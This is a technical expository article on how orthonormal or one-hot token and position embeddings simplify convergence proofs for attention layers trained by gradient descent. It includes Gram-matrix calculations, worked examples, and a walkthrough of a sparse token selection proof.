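# Orthogonal and one-hot embeddings in proofs that attention training converges

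## How attention uses token and position vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represents each token by a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, each position in the text receives a weighted average of information from other positions, and the layer's parameters determine the weights. Training adjusts the parameters by gradient descent, a long series of small steps that reduce the prediction error.

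Theorists have proved for several small transformers and artificial tasks that gradient descent trains an attention layer to follow a rule that a person can read off the parameters, such as "attend to the previous position". Many of these proofs assume that the token and position vectors are orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is zero. Often they use one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Large language models have far more tokens than dimensions, so their token vectors cannot all be orthogonal, and it matters which parts of the theorems hold without the assumption.

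### One attention head

Let the vocabulary have $S$ tokens and let sequences have $T$ positions. Each token $s$ has a token embedding $e_s$, and each position $i$ has a position embedding $p_i$. The model needs the second kind because, as Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, point out, self-attention on its own makes no use of word order. In the original transformer design the input at position $i$ is the sum

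$$x_i = e_{s_i} + p_i ,$$

a vector with $d$ coordinates. The number $d$ is the model's width.

An attention head has three parameter matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$. From $x_i$ it computes a query $Q^\top x_i$, and from every $x_j$ a key $K^\top x_j$. The inner product of query and key is the attention logit, the raw score that position $i$ gives to position $j$:

$$(Q^\top x_i)^\top (K^\top x_j) = x_i^\top A\, x_j, \qquad A = QK^\top .$$

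The softmax function turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs a weighted average of the values $Vx_j$:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, V x_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^\top A x_j)}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(x_i^\top A x_k)} .$$

The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask, which hides later positions from earlier ones. Some of the simpler models have no mask. Practical models divide the logit by $\sqrt d$, a constant that $A$ can absorb. The attention weights depend only on differences between logits, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every weight unchanged.

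$Q$ and $K$ affect the attention weights only through their product, the key–query matrix $A$, so most of the proofs train $A$ directly. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as common in recent theory. It is a simplification separate from orthogonality, because the size of a gradient step on $Q$ depends on the current $K$, so training the two factors follows a different path from training their product.

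### Adding or concatenating the position vector

Putting the sum $e_{s_i} + p_i$ into the logit and multiplying out gives four terms:

$$x_i^\top A x_j = \underbrace{e_{s_i}^\top A\, e_{s_j}}_{\text{token–token}} + \underbrace{e_{s_i}^\top A\, p_j}_{\text{token–position}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top A\, e_{s_j}}_{\text{position–token}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top A\, p_j}_{\text{position–position}} .$$

The token–token term can make one word attend to another regardless of their positions. The position–position term can make position 7 attend to position 6 whatever the words are. The mixed terms connect a word to a position, for instance by raising the score of position 1 whenever the query token is a comma.

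Ke and colleagues wrote out this expansion to argue against adding the vectors. In a trained BERT model, a language model from 2018, they found that the two mixed terms looked uniform, with no strong link between a word and its absolute position. They removed both terms and gave words and positions separate matrices. The average score on the GLUE language benchmark rose from 82.96 to 84.47, though their model also changed how BERT's special classification symbol handles position. In *DeBERTa*, He, Liu and colleagues (2020) started from the same four terms but kept both mixed terms and dropped the position–position term. The two choices are compatible because DeBERTa encodes the distance between two words instead of their absolute positions, and a word may well tend to appear at a particular distance from a related word without tending to appear at a particular place in the document.

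The alternative to adding is concatenating, which means writing the position vector underneath the token vector so that each has its own coordinates. The key–query matrix then falls into four blocks,

$$\tilde A = \begin{bmatrix} A_{\text{token–token}} & A_{\text{token–position}} \\ A_{\text{position–token}} & A_{\text{position–position}} \end{bmatrix},$$

and each term of the logit reads exactly one of them. With added vectors all four terms read the same $A$, and a change that training makes for the sake of one term can leak into the other three unless the token vectors are orthogonal to the position vectors.

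Concatenating token and position embeddings instead of adding them does not reduce what an attention-only transformer can compute. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) proves that every attention-only transformer with added embeddings can be represented exactly by one with concatenated one-hot inputs and the same number of layers and heads. This second model, called a disentangled transformer, appends each layer's output to its running state instead of adding it. For the first layer, let the columns of $Z$ be all the token and position embeddings. Then $x_i = Z\tilde x_i$, where $\tilde x_i$ is the concatenated one-hot input, and replacing the attention matrix $A$ with $\tilde A = Z^\top A Z$ leaves the logits unchanged.

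The matrix $Z^\top A Z$ has rank at most $d$, so a narrow ordinary transformer can reach only some of the possible $\tilde A$, and the construction in the other direction uses a much wider ordinary transformer. The theorem covers the functions the two networks compute, but not how they train. A gradient step on $A$ generally changes the logits differently from a gradient step on $\tilde A$ unless the columns of $Z$ are orthonormal, because the update depends on the Gram matrix $Z^\top Z$.

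### A three-token example

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and sequences of length three. With one-hot vectors the input needs five coordinates, two for the token and three for the position. Tokens and positions use different coordinates here, so adding and concatenating give the same five numbers. The sequence "a b a" becomes

$$x_1 = (1,0,\,1,0,0), \quad x_2 = (0,1,\,0,1,0), \quad x_3 = (1,0,\,0,0,1).$$

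Let every entry of $A$ be zero except one: row 5, column 4 holds the number 4. Row 5 belongs to a query at position 3 and column 4 to a key at position 2. The logits from position 3 are then

$$x_3^\top A x_1 = 0, \qquad x_3^\top A x_2 = 4, \qquad x_3^\top A x_3 = 0 .$$

Their exponentials are 1, 54.6 and 1, so the attention weights are about 0.018, 0.965 and 0.018. If $V$ passes the token coordinates through, the head outputs roughly $(0.035,\ 0.965)$ at position 3, which is almost exactly the vector for b, the previous token. Changing the three tokens would not change the weights, because the only nonzero entry is in the position–position block.

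Row 4 is still empty, so position 2 divides its attention evenly between positions 1 and 2. Writing another 4 into row 4, column 3 moves 98.2% of it to position 1. For longer sequences the whole rule is

$$A = c \sum_{i=2}^{T} p_i\, p_{i-1}^\top ,$$

with one entry for each position that has a predecessor and a strength $c$. Nothing in this formula needs one-hot vectors. If the token and position embeddings together are orthonormal, $x_i^\top A x_j$ equals $c$ when $j = i-1$ and zero otherwise. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give this object a letter of its own. Their matrix $M$ maps each position vector to the one before it, and it is the transpose of the sum above. They prove that, from a suitable starting point, training moves their networks only along a few such readable matrices.

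One attention pattern on one input is not enough to identify which rule the head has learned. If the matrix's only nonzero entry is instead a 4 in row 1, column 2, the entry for "query token a, key token b", the logits from position 3 on "a b a" are again 0, 4, 0 and the attention weights are identical. On "b a a", however, the earlier position entry still selects position 2, while the token entry selects position 1.

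### Why interpretability researchers want a guarantee

A position-selection rule fixes which positions receive attention. One example is "attend to the previous position". Wang and colleagues study the rule "attend to the positions named in the query", in a task where the query lists $q$ positions and the correct output is the average of the tokens there. Nichani and colleagues study the rule "attend to the parent", where each position has at most one "parent" among the earlier positions and the network has to learn which one.

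These rules matter outside toy problems because they are parts of circuits. An induction head, for example, is a two-layer circuit that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Its first layer attends to the previous position, and its second layer uses the result to find the match. Musat and colleagues argue that skill acquisition in language models is still mostly unpredictable, which poses safety risks, and that a better theory of how circuits form could reduce them.

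Interpretability research tries to recover a network's algorithm from its parameters and activations, but a good score on a task does not establish which algorithm the network uses. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that learn nested brackets. A natural algorithm for this task keeps a stack of open brackets, and earlier work had found attention patterns that looked like one. Wen and colleagues proved that the set of optimal networks is far larger than the set with stack-like patterns, and that the attention of a single layer can even be "nearly randomized" with no loss of function. In their experiments, networks with at least 97% accuracy typically did not show the stack-like pattern. They conclude that understanding the solutions requires analyzing the optimization process.

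Many papers show that some setting of the parameters implements a given rule, without showing that training finds that setting. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) constructs two-layer transformers that act as induction heads. It includes the caveat that gradient descent need not find such a solution, then proves that gradient descent does find one in a reduced version of the model.

### What a convergence proof claims

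Write $\theta$ for all the trained parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, the measure of error. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ repeats the update

$$\theta(t+1) = \theta(t) - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta(t)) .$$

Proofs often replace gradient descent with gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters follow the differential equation $\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)$. They also tend to use the population loss, which averages the error over the whole data distribution instead of the finite sample used in real training. This removes sampling noise, so if the distribution is symmetric across positions, the gradient is too. Wang and colleagues rely on this symmetry and list extending the result from population loss to finite samples as an open question.

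"Convergence" has two common meanings in these proofs. The first is that the loss falls below any chosen $\epsilon$ after a finite number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove that, with one-hot positions and parameters that start at zero, this takes on the order of $T^2 d / (\eta\epsilon)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. The second adds a statement about the attention itself. This is more informative because a loss bound alone does not identify the learned rule, as the bracket networks show. Nichani and colleagues prove that, after training, each position that has a parent gives that parent an attention weight of at least $1 - O(1/T)$.

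The second meaning is convergence in direction. In the three-token example, a strength of $c = 4$ put 96.5% of the attention on the right position and $c = 10$ would put 99.99% there, but no finite $c$ reaches 100%. When sharper attention keeps lowering the loss, the parameters grow forever and have no limit, but their direction, $\theta(t)/\lVert\theta(t)\rVert$, may still have one. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, identify it as a max-margin direction, the direction of the shortest vector that scores each selected token above every other token in its sequence by at least one. Their result for gradient descent on general data is local, meaning that training must start close enough to such a direction. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) has a weaker theorem, which identifies the limiting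 direction if gradient flow converges in direction but doesn't establish whether it does.

### One-hot, orthonormal and nearly orthogonal vectors

Unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are orthonormal if $u_i^\top u_j = 0$ for every pair $i \ne j$, and nearly orthogonal, with overlap $\delta$, if $|u_i^\top u_j| \le \delta$ for every such pair. One-hot vectors are the simplest orthonormal set, and every other orthonormal set in the same dimension is a rotation of them. Wang and colleagues use both one-hot position vectors, which need $T$ dimensions, and nearly orthogonal ones, whose coordinates are all plus or minus the same number and which need on the order of $q \log T / \delta^2$ dimensions.

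Exact orthogonality remains a standard assumption. Musat and colleagues require token and position embeddings to be orthonormal, but the architecture they describe uses sinusoidal position vectors, and in the usual sinusoidal scheme the vectors for neighboring positions are far from orthogonal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) calls the assumption "orthonormal embeddings", and a step in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026) requires the position vectors to be orthogonal.

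The cost is dimension. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually orthogonal nonzero vectors, so $S$ tokens and $T$ positions need

$$d \ge S + T .$$

Orthonormal token and position vectors take few dimensions in experiments. Nichani and colleagues trained networks with 10 tokens and 20 positions, which makes 30 input dimensions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes models with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, a context of 131,072 positions and a width of 2,880. Orthonormal vectors for all of these tokens and positions would take 332,160 dimensions, about 115 times the actual width. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a vocabulary of 128K, training sequences of up to a million tokens and a width of 7,168 for the larger version, so orthonormal vectors would take roughly 160 times that width.

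The count for positions is partly hypothetical because the gpt-oss models add no position vectors to the input. They instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Even without positions, their vocabulary has about 70 tokens for every embedding dimension.

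## What orthogonality does to the training equations

Proving that an attention layer converges to a readable rule requires tracking its logits from one gradient step to the next. Training updates the key–query matrix $A$, and changes to $A$ affect the logits only through the embeddings, so how far each logit moves depends on the inner products between embeddings.

### The Gram-matrix formula

Keep the embeddings fixed, and write all $n = S + T$ of them, tokens and positions together, as the columns $u_1, \dots, u_n$ of a $d \times n$ matrix $U$ (the matrix $Z$ of the previous section). The table of logits is

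$$M = U^\top A\, U, \qquad M_{ab} = u_a^\top A\, u_b .$$

Entry $M_{ab}$ is the score that vector $a$ on the query side gives vector $b$ on the key side. With added embeddings, the four terms of a logit are four entries of this table, so the loss depends on $A$ only through $M$. Let $G = \partial L / \partial M$ be the table of partial derivatives. Since $A_{ij}$ enters $M_{ab}$ with the coefficient $U_{ia} U_{jb}$, the chain rule gives

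$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = U G\, U^\top = \sum_{a,b} G_{ab}\, u_a u_b^\top .$$

Gradient flow on $A$ is therefore $\dot A = -U G\, U^\top$. Multiplying by $U^\top$ from the left and by $U$ from the right turns this into an equation for the logits:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = -\,\Gamma\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial M}\, \Gamma, \qquad \Gamma = U^\top U .$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all embedding vectors. Because $M$ is linear in $A$, gradient descent with finite steps follows the same formula, $M(t+1) = M(t) - \eta\, \Gamma G\, \Gamma$.

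If the embeddings are orthonormal, $\Gamma$ is the identity and $\dot M_{ab} = -G_{ab}$, so each logit moves only by its own derivative. (The entries still influence one another through $G$, because the logits of one query share a softmax.) If the embeddings overlap, the update is

$$\dot M_{ab} = -\sum_{c,e} \Gamma_{ac}\, G_{ce}\, \Gamma_{eb} ,$$

and every derivative in the table contributes, weighted by the overlap on the query side and the overlap on the key side.

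Three positions are enough to see the effect. Let the logits depend on positions only, start from $A = 0$, and train positions 2 and 3 to attend to their predecessors with the loss $-\log w_{21} - \log w_{32}$. Suppose neighboring position vectors have inner product 0.5 and positions 1 and 3 are orthogonal. The logits from position 3 then start to move at these rates:

| Logit from position 3 to | Orthonormal vectors | Overlapping vectors |
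|---|---|---|
| position 1 | −0.333 | +0.125 |
| position 2 (the target) | +0.667 | +0.208 |
| position 3 | −0.333 | −0.125 |

When the position vectors overlap, position 3's logit for position 1 rises, even though its own derivative would lower it. This happens because training also increases position 2's attention to position 1, and half of that update carries over to position 3, whose vector overlaps with position 2's. The correct position's lead over position 1 grows at one twelfth of the rate with orthonormal vectors.

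The loss still falls, since $dL/dt = -\lVert U G\, U^\top \rVert_F^2 \le 0$. If the embeddings are linearly independent, $\Gamma$ is invertible and $\Gamma G\, \Gamma$ vanishes only where $G$ does, so the stationary logit tables are the same as for one-hot vectors. The path and speed of training change. In the eigenvector basis of $\Gamma$, the formula multiplies each component of $G$ by a product of two eigenvalues. The eigenvalues in the example are about 1.71, 1 and 0.29, so the fastest component moves 34 times as fast as the slowest for the same gradient.

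In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) skip the matrix $A$ and start from the decoupled equation. They define the same kind of table for a one-layer model without position vectors, describe the usual weights as one way of parametrizing it, and treat its entries as free variables. A training sequence whose last token is $m$ then changes only row $m$ of the table, and the attention weights for that query depend only on that row. With a trained $A$ and overlapping embeddings, the same sequence would also change every row $m'$ for which $\Gamma_{m'm}$ is not zero. They note that such a table would be too large to train directly at realistic vocabulary sizes. For the 50,272 tokens of OPT-175B, a language model they mention, it would have about 2.5 billion entries.

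The formula assumes a merged $A$. If $Q$ and $K$ train separately, the same calculation gives

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = -\,\Gamma G\, (U^\top K K^\top U) \;-\; (U^\top Q Q^\top U)\, G\, \Gamma ,$$

which mixes the derivatives through the current weights even when $\Gamma$ is the identity. Nothing moves at all from $Q = K = 0$. The change can affect the final result as well as the path. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) proves, for orthogonal data and a suitably aligned starting point, that gradient flow on separate factors implicitly keeps the nuclear norm of the combined matrix small. That norm is the sum of the singular values, and keeping it small favors matrices of low rank.

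The other assumption is that the embeddings stay fixed during training. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) also writes attention in terms of a token-level logit table, but it trains the embedding matrix along with the other parameters. Its training equations therefore include one for the embeddings, and $\Gamma$ changes during training.

### Rotating the one-hot vectors

Every orthonormal set is a rotation of the one-hot vectors, possibly combined with a reflection. This holds even when $d > n$, because we can add unit vectors to complete the set to an orthonormal basis.

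Suppose one model trains on one-hot vectors and another on the rotated set, both with a merged $A$, zero initial weights and plain gradient descent. Both logit tables start at zero and follow the rule $M(t+1) = M(t) - \eta G$, so they agree at every step, as do the attention weights and the losses. A proof for one-hot vectors therefore covers all orthonormal embeddings in this setting. With independent Gaussian starting weights, individual runs differ, but their distribution is the same for both models because rotating a Gaussian matrix doesn't change its distribution.

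This equivalence can fail for optimizers that treat each coordinate separately. Adam, a very common choice for training transformers, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. Its first step therefore moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size. Take two embeddings and let $-G$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. With one-hot vectors, Adam's first step raises both diagonal logits by $\eta$. Now rotate the embeddings by 45 degrees, to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The negative gradient on $A$ becomes

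$$\begin{bmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{bmatrix},$$

and since all four entries are positive, Adam adds $\eta$ to each. The first logit rises by $2\eta$ and the second does not move. Muon, a newer optimizer that sets the singular values of the update matrix to one, does not have this problem, because a rotation leaves singular values alone.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, compared one-hot vectors with a rotated set in an experiment. They trained a single layer of linear attention, which has no softmax, to predict how many collisions each of 20 agents on a ring of 360 positions would have. One model used one-hot position vectors, and the other used sinusoidal vectors chosen to be exactly orthogonal. The one-hot model's error was about $10^{-7}$, both for 20 agents and for groups of 2 to 40, and the sinusoidal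 model converged and generalized in the same way.

The learned matrices looked different, however, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the sinusoidal one hard to interpret. The choice of coordinates is part of the reason. In one-hot coordinates, an ideal solution is a band of ones for all pairs within collision range. In sinusoidal coordinates, it is a diagonal matrix holding the Fourier transform of that band, so the rule visible in $M = U^\top A U$ need not be visible in $A$. Linear attention adds another ambiguity, because doubling a logit and halving the value of the corresponding key leaves the output unchanged. After a transformation that removes such ambiguities, the learned matrices matched the theoretical ones to a mean squared distance of about $10^{-4}$.

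The sinusoidal vectors in this experiment are orthogonal, but each has squared length 180, so they are not orthonormal. Under gradient flow, $\Gamma = 180\, I$ makes the logits change $180^2 = 32{,}400$ times as fast as they would with orthonormal vectors, but the value weights only 180 times as fast. The model can therefore reach the same function as one with orthonormal vectors by a different path.

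### Symmetry

The second benefit of orthogonality is that it preserves symmetries of the data. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix that relabels the positions, and suppose that the relabelling changes neither the data distribution nor the Gram matrix, so that $P\, \Gamma P^\top = \Gamma$. If the rest of the network also treats the relabelled positions alike, the population loss is the same at $M$ and at $P M P^\top$. Differentiating this equality gives

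$$G(P M P^\top) = P\, G(M)\, P^\top .$$

Training starts at $M = 0$, which no relabelling changes. Hence $G = P G P^\top$ at the first step, and the update $\Gamma G\, \Gamma$ and the new $M$ have the same symmetry. The same argument applies at each later step, so $M$ keeps this symmetry throughout training.

That set can be very small. If every relabelling of $T$ positions qualifies, the position–position block has one number on the diagonal and another everywhere else, so two unknowns replace $T^2$. If only cyclic shifts qualify, each row is a shifted copy of the row above and $T$ unknowns remain. A causal mask distinguishes early positions from late ones, so in causal models the argument applies more naturally to tokens. Nichani and colleagues assume, for instance, that relabelling the tokens leaves the distribution of their random transition rules unchanged. The $S \times S$ matrix of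 their second layer then changes only along

$$I - \tfrac{1}{S} \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top ,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, and a single number describes it. Symmetry alone would leave two numbers, but adding a constant to a whole row of logits does not change the softmax, so each row of the gradient sums to zero.

Orthogonality is sufficient for this argument but not necessary. If every pair of vectors has the same inner product $\rho$, even a large one, all relabellings preserve $\Gamma$. A single draw of random vectors has small but unequal inner products, which break the symmetry. The equations then contain the unknowns that the argument had eliminated.

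With so few unknowns, training can reduce to an equation for a single number. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) contains a clean case for plain gradient descent on a $K \times K$ matrix that stores associations. From a zero start, each column trains independently of the others, and all entries of a column except the diagonal one stay equal. The proof then needs only to study a recursion of the form

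$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{a}{e^{x_t} + b} - c, \qquad x_0 = 0,$$

whose fixed point is $x^* = \log\frac{a - bc}{c}$. The slope of the fraction never exceeds $a/4b$ in size, so the distance to $x^*$ shrinks at most by the factor $1 - a/4b$ per step, which bounds the training time from below. For attention, *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) likewise assumes an orthogonal setting and zero initial weights. Its sequences mix tokens typical of a class with background tokens, and two coupled numbers describe the training, one for the output-value weights and one for how sharply the layer attends to the class tokens.

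Some proofs use rotations in place of relabellings. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, study a two-layer model that sees $N$ pairs of items and labels and has to give the label of a queried item. The data draw fresh random vectors for each sequence, from a distribution that rotations leave unchanged. For each $D \times D$ block $W$ of the weights, Muşat and colleagues show that

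$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right] = F\; \mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right] F^\top$$

for a large family of orthogonal matrices $F$. Take $F$ to be diagonal with a single $-1$, and the equation forces the off-diagonal entries in that row and column to be zero. Take $F$ to swap two coordinates, and it forces two diagonal entries to be equal. A matrix that passes every such test is a multiple of the identity. Blocks that link the positions of items and labels have a little more freedom, and in total 19 numbers describe the $28D^2$ weights throughout training.

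That theorem assumes zero initialization, population loss and rotation-invariant data, but not orthonormal vectors. Muşat and colleagues add orthonormality later, to prove that the induction head emerges after a time of order $N^2$. For that proof they also train only three of the 19 numbers, because their experiments showed that these three make up the induction head and change in much the same way during training without the other 16.

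Symmetry can also prevent learning. Two attention heads in the same layer that start out identical receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. For this reason, Nichani and colleagues started their multi-head experiments from small random weights. They left a proof for several heads to future work.

### The equivalence theorem as a justification

Authors who assume orthogonality usually argue that the assumption should be harmless. Nichani and colleagues, for example, cite their theorem that every attention-only transformer has a disentangled equivalent.

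The proof builds the disentangled network layer by layer. Suppose each layer has one head. After the first layer, the ordinary transformer's state combines columns of $U$, which come from the input, with columns of $VU$, which the head has written. The disentangled transformer stores the coefficients of these columns separately, and the second-layer logits agree if its attention matrix is

$$\tilde A_2 = Z_1^\top A_2\, Z_1, \qquad Z_1 = [\,U,\; VU\,] .$$

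Later layers repeat the step, so the disentangled state, which starts with $S+T$ coordinates, grows at each layer by a factor of one plus the number of heads. With GPT-2-small's 12 layers of 12 heads, the total factor is $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion. This size doesn't invalidate a theorem about which functions exist, but it shows that the disentangled network is a tool for analysis.

The theorem does not cover training, where the second layer brings in more inner products than those between embeddings. By the same calculation as before, while $V$ is fixed, the second-layer logits of the ordinary transformer train through the Gram matrix

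$$Z_1^\top Z_1 = \begin{bmatrix} U^\top U & U^\top V U \\ U^\top V^\top U & U^\top V^\top V U \end{bmatrix} .$$

For the disentangled transformer, the corresponding matrix is always the identity. For the ordinary transformer, orthonormal embeddings make only the upper left block the identity. The whole matrix is the identity only if $V$ also copies every embedding at full length into a subspace orthogonal to all the original embeddings, which requires $2(S+T)$ dimensions. If $V$ starts at zero, the other three blocks start at zero too, and the second layer cannot use the first layer's output until $V$ has grown. Training $V$ also changes $Z_1$, so the second-layer logits change even if $A_2$ stays fixed.

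Muşat and colleagues defend the disentangled design by comparing it to a very wide ordinary transformer, in which all activations become almost orthogonal. The comparison is fair for a random $V$ of suitable scale, but training changes $V$.

Even without $V$, two sets of weights that compute the same function can train differently. For $A = QK^\top$, gradient flow on $Q$ and $K$ keeps $Q^\top Q - K^\top K$ constant, so two networks that start with the same $A$ but different values of this quantity generally follow different paths. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) argues that conserved quantities of this kind can slow training, and proposes training on a reduced space in which each function appears once.

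Experiments give some evidence that training an ordinary transformer ends near the solution that the theory predicts. Nichani and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with extra nonlinear layers in between, on fixed random embeddings for 10 tokens and 20 positions in 30 dimensions. The second-layer Gram matrix cannot be the identity at that width, because that would require 60 dimensions. The first layer's average attention still came close to the pattern that their theorem predicts for the disentangled model. In one of their tests, positions without a parent seemed to attend to the first token, whereas in the disentangled model they spread their attention evenly. Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on 32 tokens and 32 positions and computed its logit tables from the embeddings. The large entries in the first layer's position–position block were just below the diagonal,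 which matches the rule "attend to the previous position". Both experiments are small, and they compare the trained networks, not how the networks changed during training.

### Choosing a basis or drawing random vectors

Ustaomeroglu and Qu set the dimension equal to the vocabulary size, $d = S$, because this allows orthogonal embeddings and exact theorems. They prove that one layer of linear attention needs this many dimensions to represent every possible pairwise interaction between tokens exactly. At $d = S$, any linearly independent embeddings can represent the same logit tables as one-hot vectors, so choosing an orthonormal basis does not reduce expressive power. The choice does affect training, because a basis that is not orthonormal brings $\Gamma$ back into the update. For smaller dimensions, they expect random projections to give only a small approximation gap, and they prove an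 approximate version of the representation theorem, but their convergence theorem still assumes $d = S$.

Another common reason for assuming orthogonality is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) require orthonormal vectors for all tokens, all positions and all pairs of a token and a position, and remark in a footnote that random Gaussian vectors approximate this in practice. With 100 tokens and 100 positions, they would need 10,200 vectors. They prove that a transformer with suitable weights exists but do not analyze training. For such a construction, small overlaps are harmless as long as the errors they cause stay below the gap between the right score and the next best.

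*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) uses random embeddings to study training. It describes weight matrices as associative memories, which are weighted sums of outer products $v_j u_i^\top$. Multiplying such a matrix by $u_i$ returns $v_j$ plus some noise, because the vectors are only nearly orthogonal. The gradient $\sum_{a,b} G_{ab}\, u_a u_b^\top$ has the same form, so if $A$ starts at zero, it is an associative memory at every step.

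In training, the noise enters every update. Write $\Gamma = I + E$, where $E$ holds the overlaps. Then

$$\Gamma G\, \Gamma = G + EG + GE + EGE .$$

Each entry of $EG$ is a sum over up to $n$ vectors, so it can be large even if every overlap is small. When the vectors outnumber the dimensions, $\Gamma$ has an eigenvalue of zero and $E$ has an eigenvalue of $-1$, so some combinations of logits cannot move at all, however small the overlaps are. Muşat and colleagues mention whitening, a linear transformation that removes correlations from the inputs, as another way to obtain orthonormal vectors. Whitening does not help in this case because no linear transformation can make linearly dependent vectors orthonormal.

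## Two one-layer proofs: selecting by position and selecting by content

When embeddings are exactly orthonormal, the overlap matrix $E$ is zero, and one can prove how a softmax attention head evolves from zero weights to convergence. Wang and colleagues do this for a head that selects tokens by position, and Huang, Cheng and Liang (2023), in *In-Context Convergence of Transformers*, do it for one that selects them by content.

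### The sparse token selection task

In Wang and colleagues' task, a sequence consists of $T$ token vectors $g_1, \dots, g_T$, which are independent standard Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions. (Here $d$ counts only the token's coordinates, not the position's.) A query names a set $y$ of $q$ positions, uniformly random for each sequence, and the correct output is the average of the tokens there:

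$$\frac1q \sum_{i \in y} g_i .$$

The input at position $i$ concatenates $g_i$ with a one-hot position vector $p_i$. The query is an extra column whose token part is zero and whose position part is the sum $p_y = \sum_{i \in y} p_i$. For example, a query for positions 2, 5 and 9 has a 1 in three coordinates. The query attends to the $T$ positions but not to itself.

On this task, a fully connected network with fewer than $Td$ neurons in its first layer has an expected squared error of at least $\frac{T-q}{Tq(T-1)}$, however long it trains. This lower bound is small (0.00165 for $T=200$ and $q=3$), but the attention head has no such lower bound and needs a width of only $d + T$.

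The theorem for one-hot positions covers joint training of $A$ and $V$ by gradient descent on the population squared loss. It assumes that both matrices start at zero, that $2 \le q < T/4$, that $\eta \le 1/(20d^2)$, and that the target error $\epsilon$ is below $\frac{dT}{100\,q(T-q)}$. The loss is then at most $\epsilon$ after

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{T^2 d}{\eta\,\epsilon}\right)$$

steps, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues ran experiments with $T=200$, $q=3$ and $d=5$. For these sizes, the largest permitted $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ put the expression at about 6 billion steps, before constants and logarithms. Their runs, which resampled the position vectors at every step, converged in roughly 10,000. The theorem is a guarantee of convergence, and a poor estimate of how long training takes.

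### Reducing the weights to two numbers

The proof rests on a lemma about the form of the weights. At every step $t$ there are two numbers, $C(t)$ and $\alpha(t)$, such that

$$A(t) = C(t)\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I_T - \frac1T \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V(t) = \alpha(t)\,\begin{bmatrix} I_d & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

For the sizes above, the two matrices have 43,050 entries in total. $V$ copies the token, scaled by $\alpha$, and discards the position. $A$ compares each position vector with the query: a named position gets the logit $C(1 - q/T)$ and every other position gets $-Cq/T$, so the gap is exactly $C$. Each named position therefore receives the attention weight

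$$s_+ = \frac{1}{q + (T-q)\,e^{-C}} .$$

With $T = 200$ and $q = 3$, this gives:

| $C$ | Total attention on the three named positions | Best value scale $\alpha^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 5 | 69% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 1.0 |

The last column is the $\alpha$ that minimizes the loss when $C$ is held at the given value. It appears in the first of the two update equations:

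$$\alpha(t+1) = \alpha + \eta\, s_+\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha^*}\right), \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{(T-q)\,s_+}{Tq\,s_+^2 - 2q\,s_+ + 1},$$

$$C(t+1) = C + \frac{\eta\, d}{q\,(T-1)}\;\alpha\,\rho\,(1-\rho)\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{T\rho - q}{T-q}\right),$$

where $\rho = q s_+$ is the total attention on the named positions.

$\alpha$ has to change first, because while $\alpha = 0$ the head outputs zero whatever its attention weights are, so the gradient on $C$ is zero. Within order $T \log(d/\epsilon)/\eta$ steps, $\alpha$ grows almost to 1. It then moves toward $\alpha^*$, which changes as attention sharpens. When the named positions receive only a tenth of the attention, their tokens have little weight in the head's output, and a larger $\alpha$ partly compensates. Once attention is sharp, $\alpha^*$ returns to 1.

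If $\alpha$ went too far above $\alpha^*$, the last bracket of the $C$ equation would become negative and attention would spread out again. Much of the proof is an induction showing that $\alpha$ never gets that large, so $C$ never falls.

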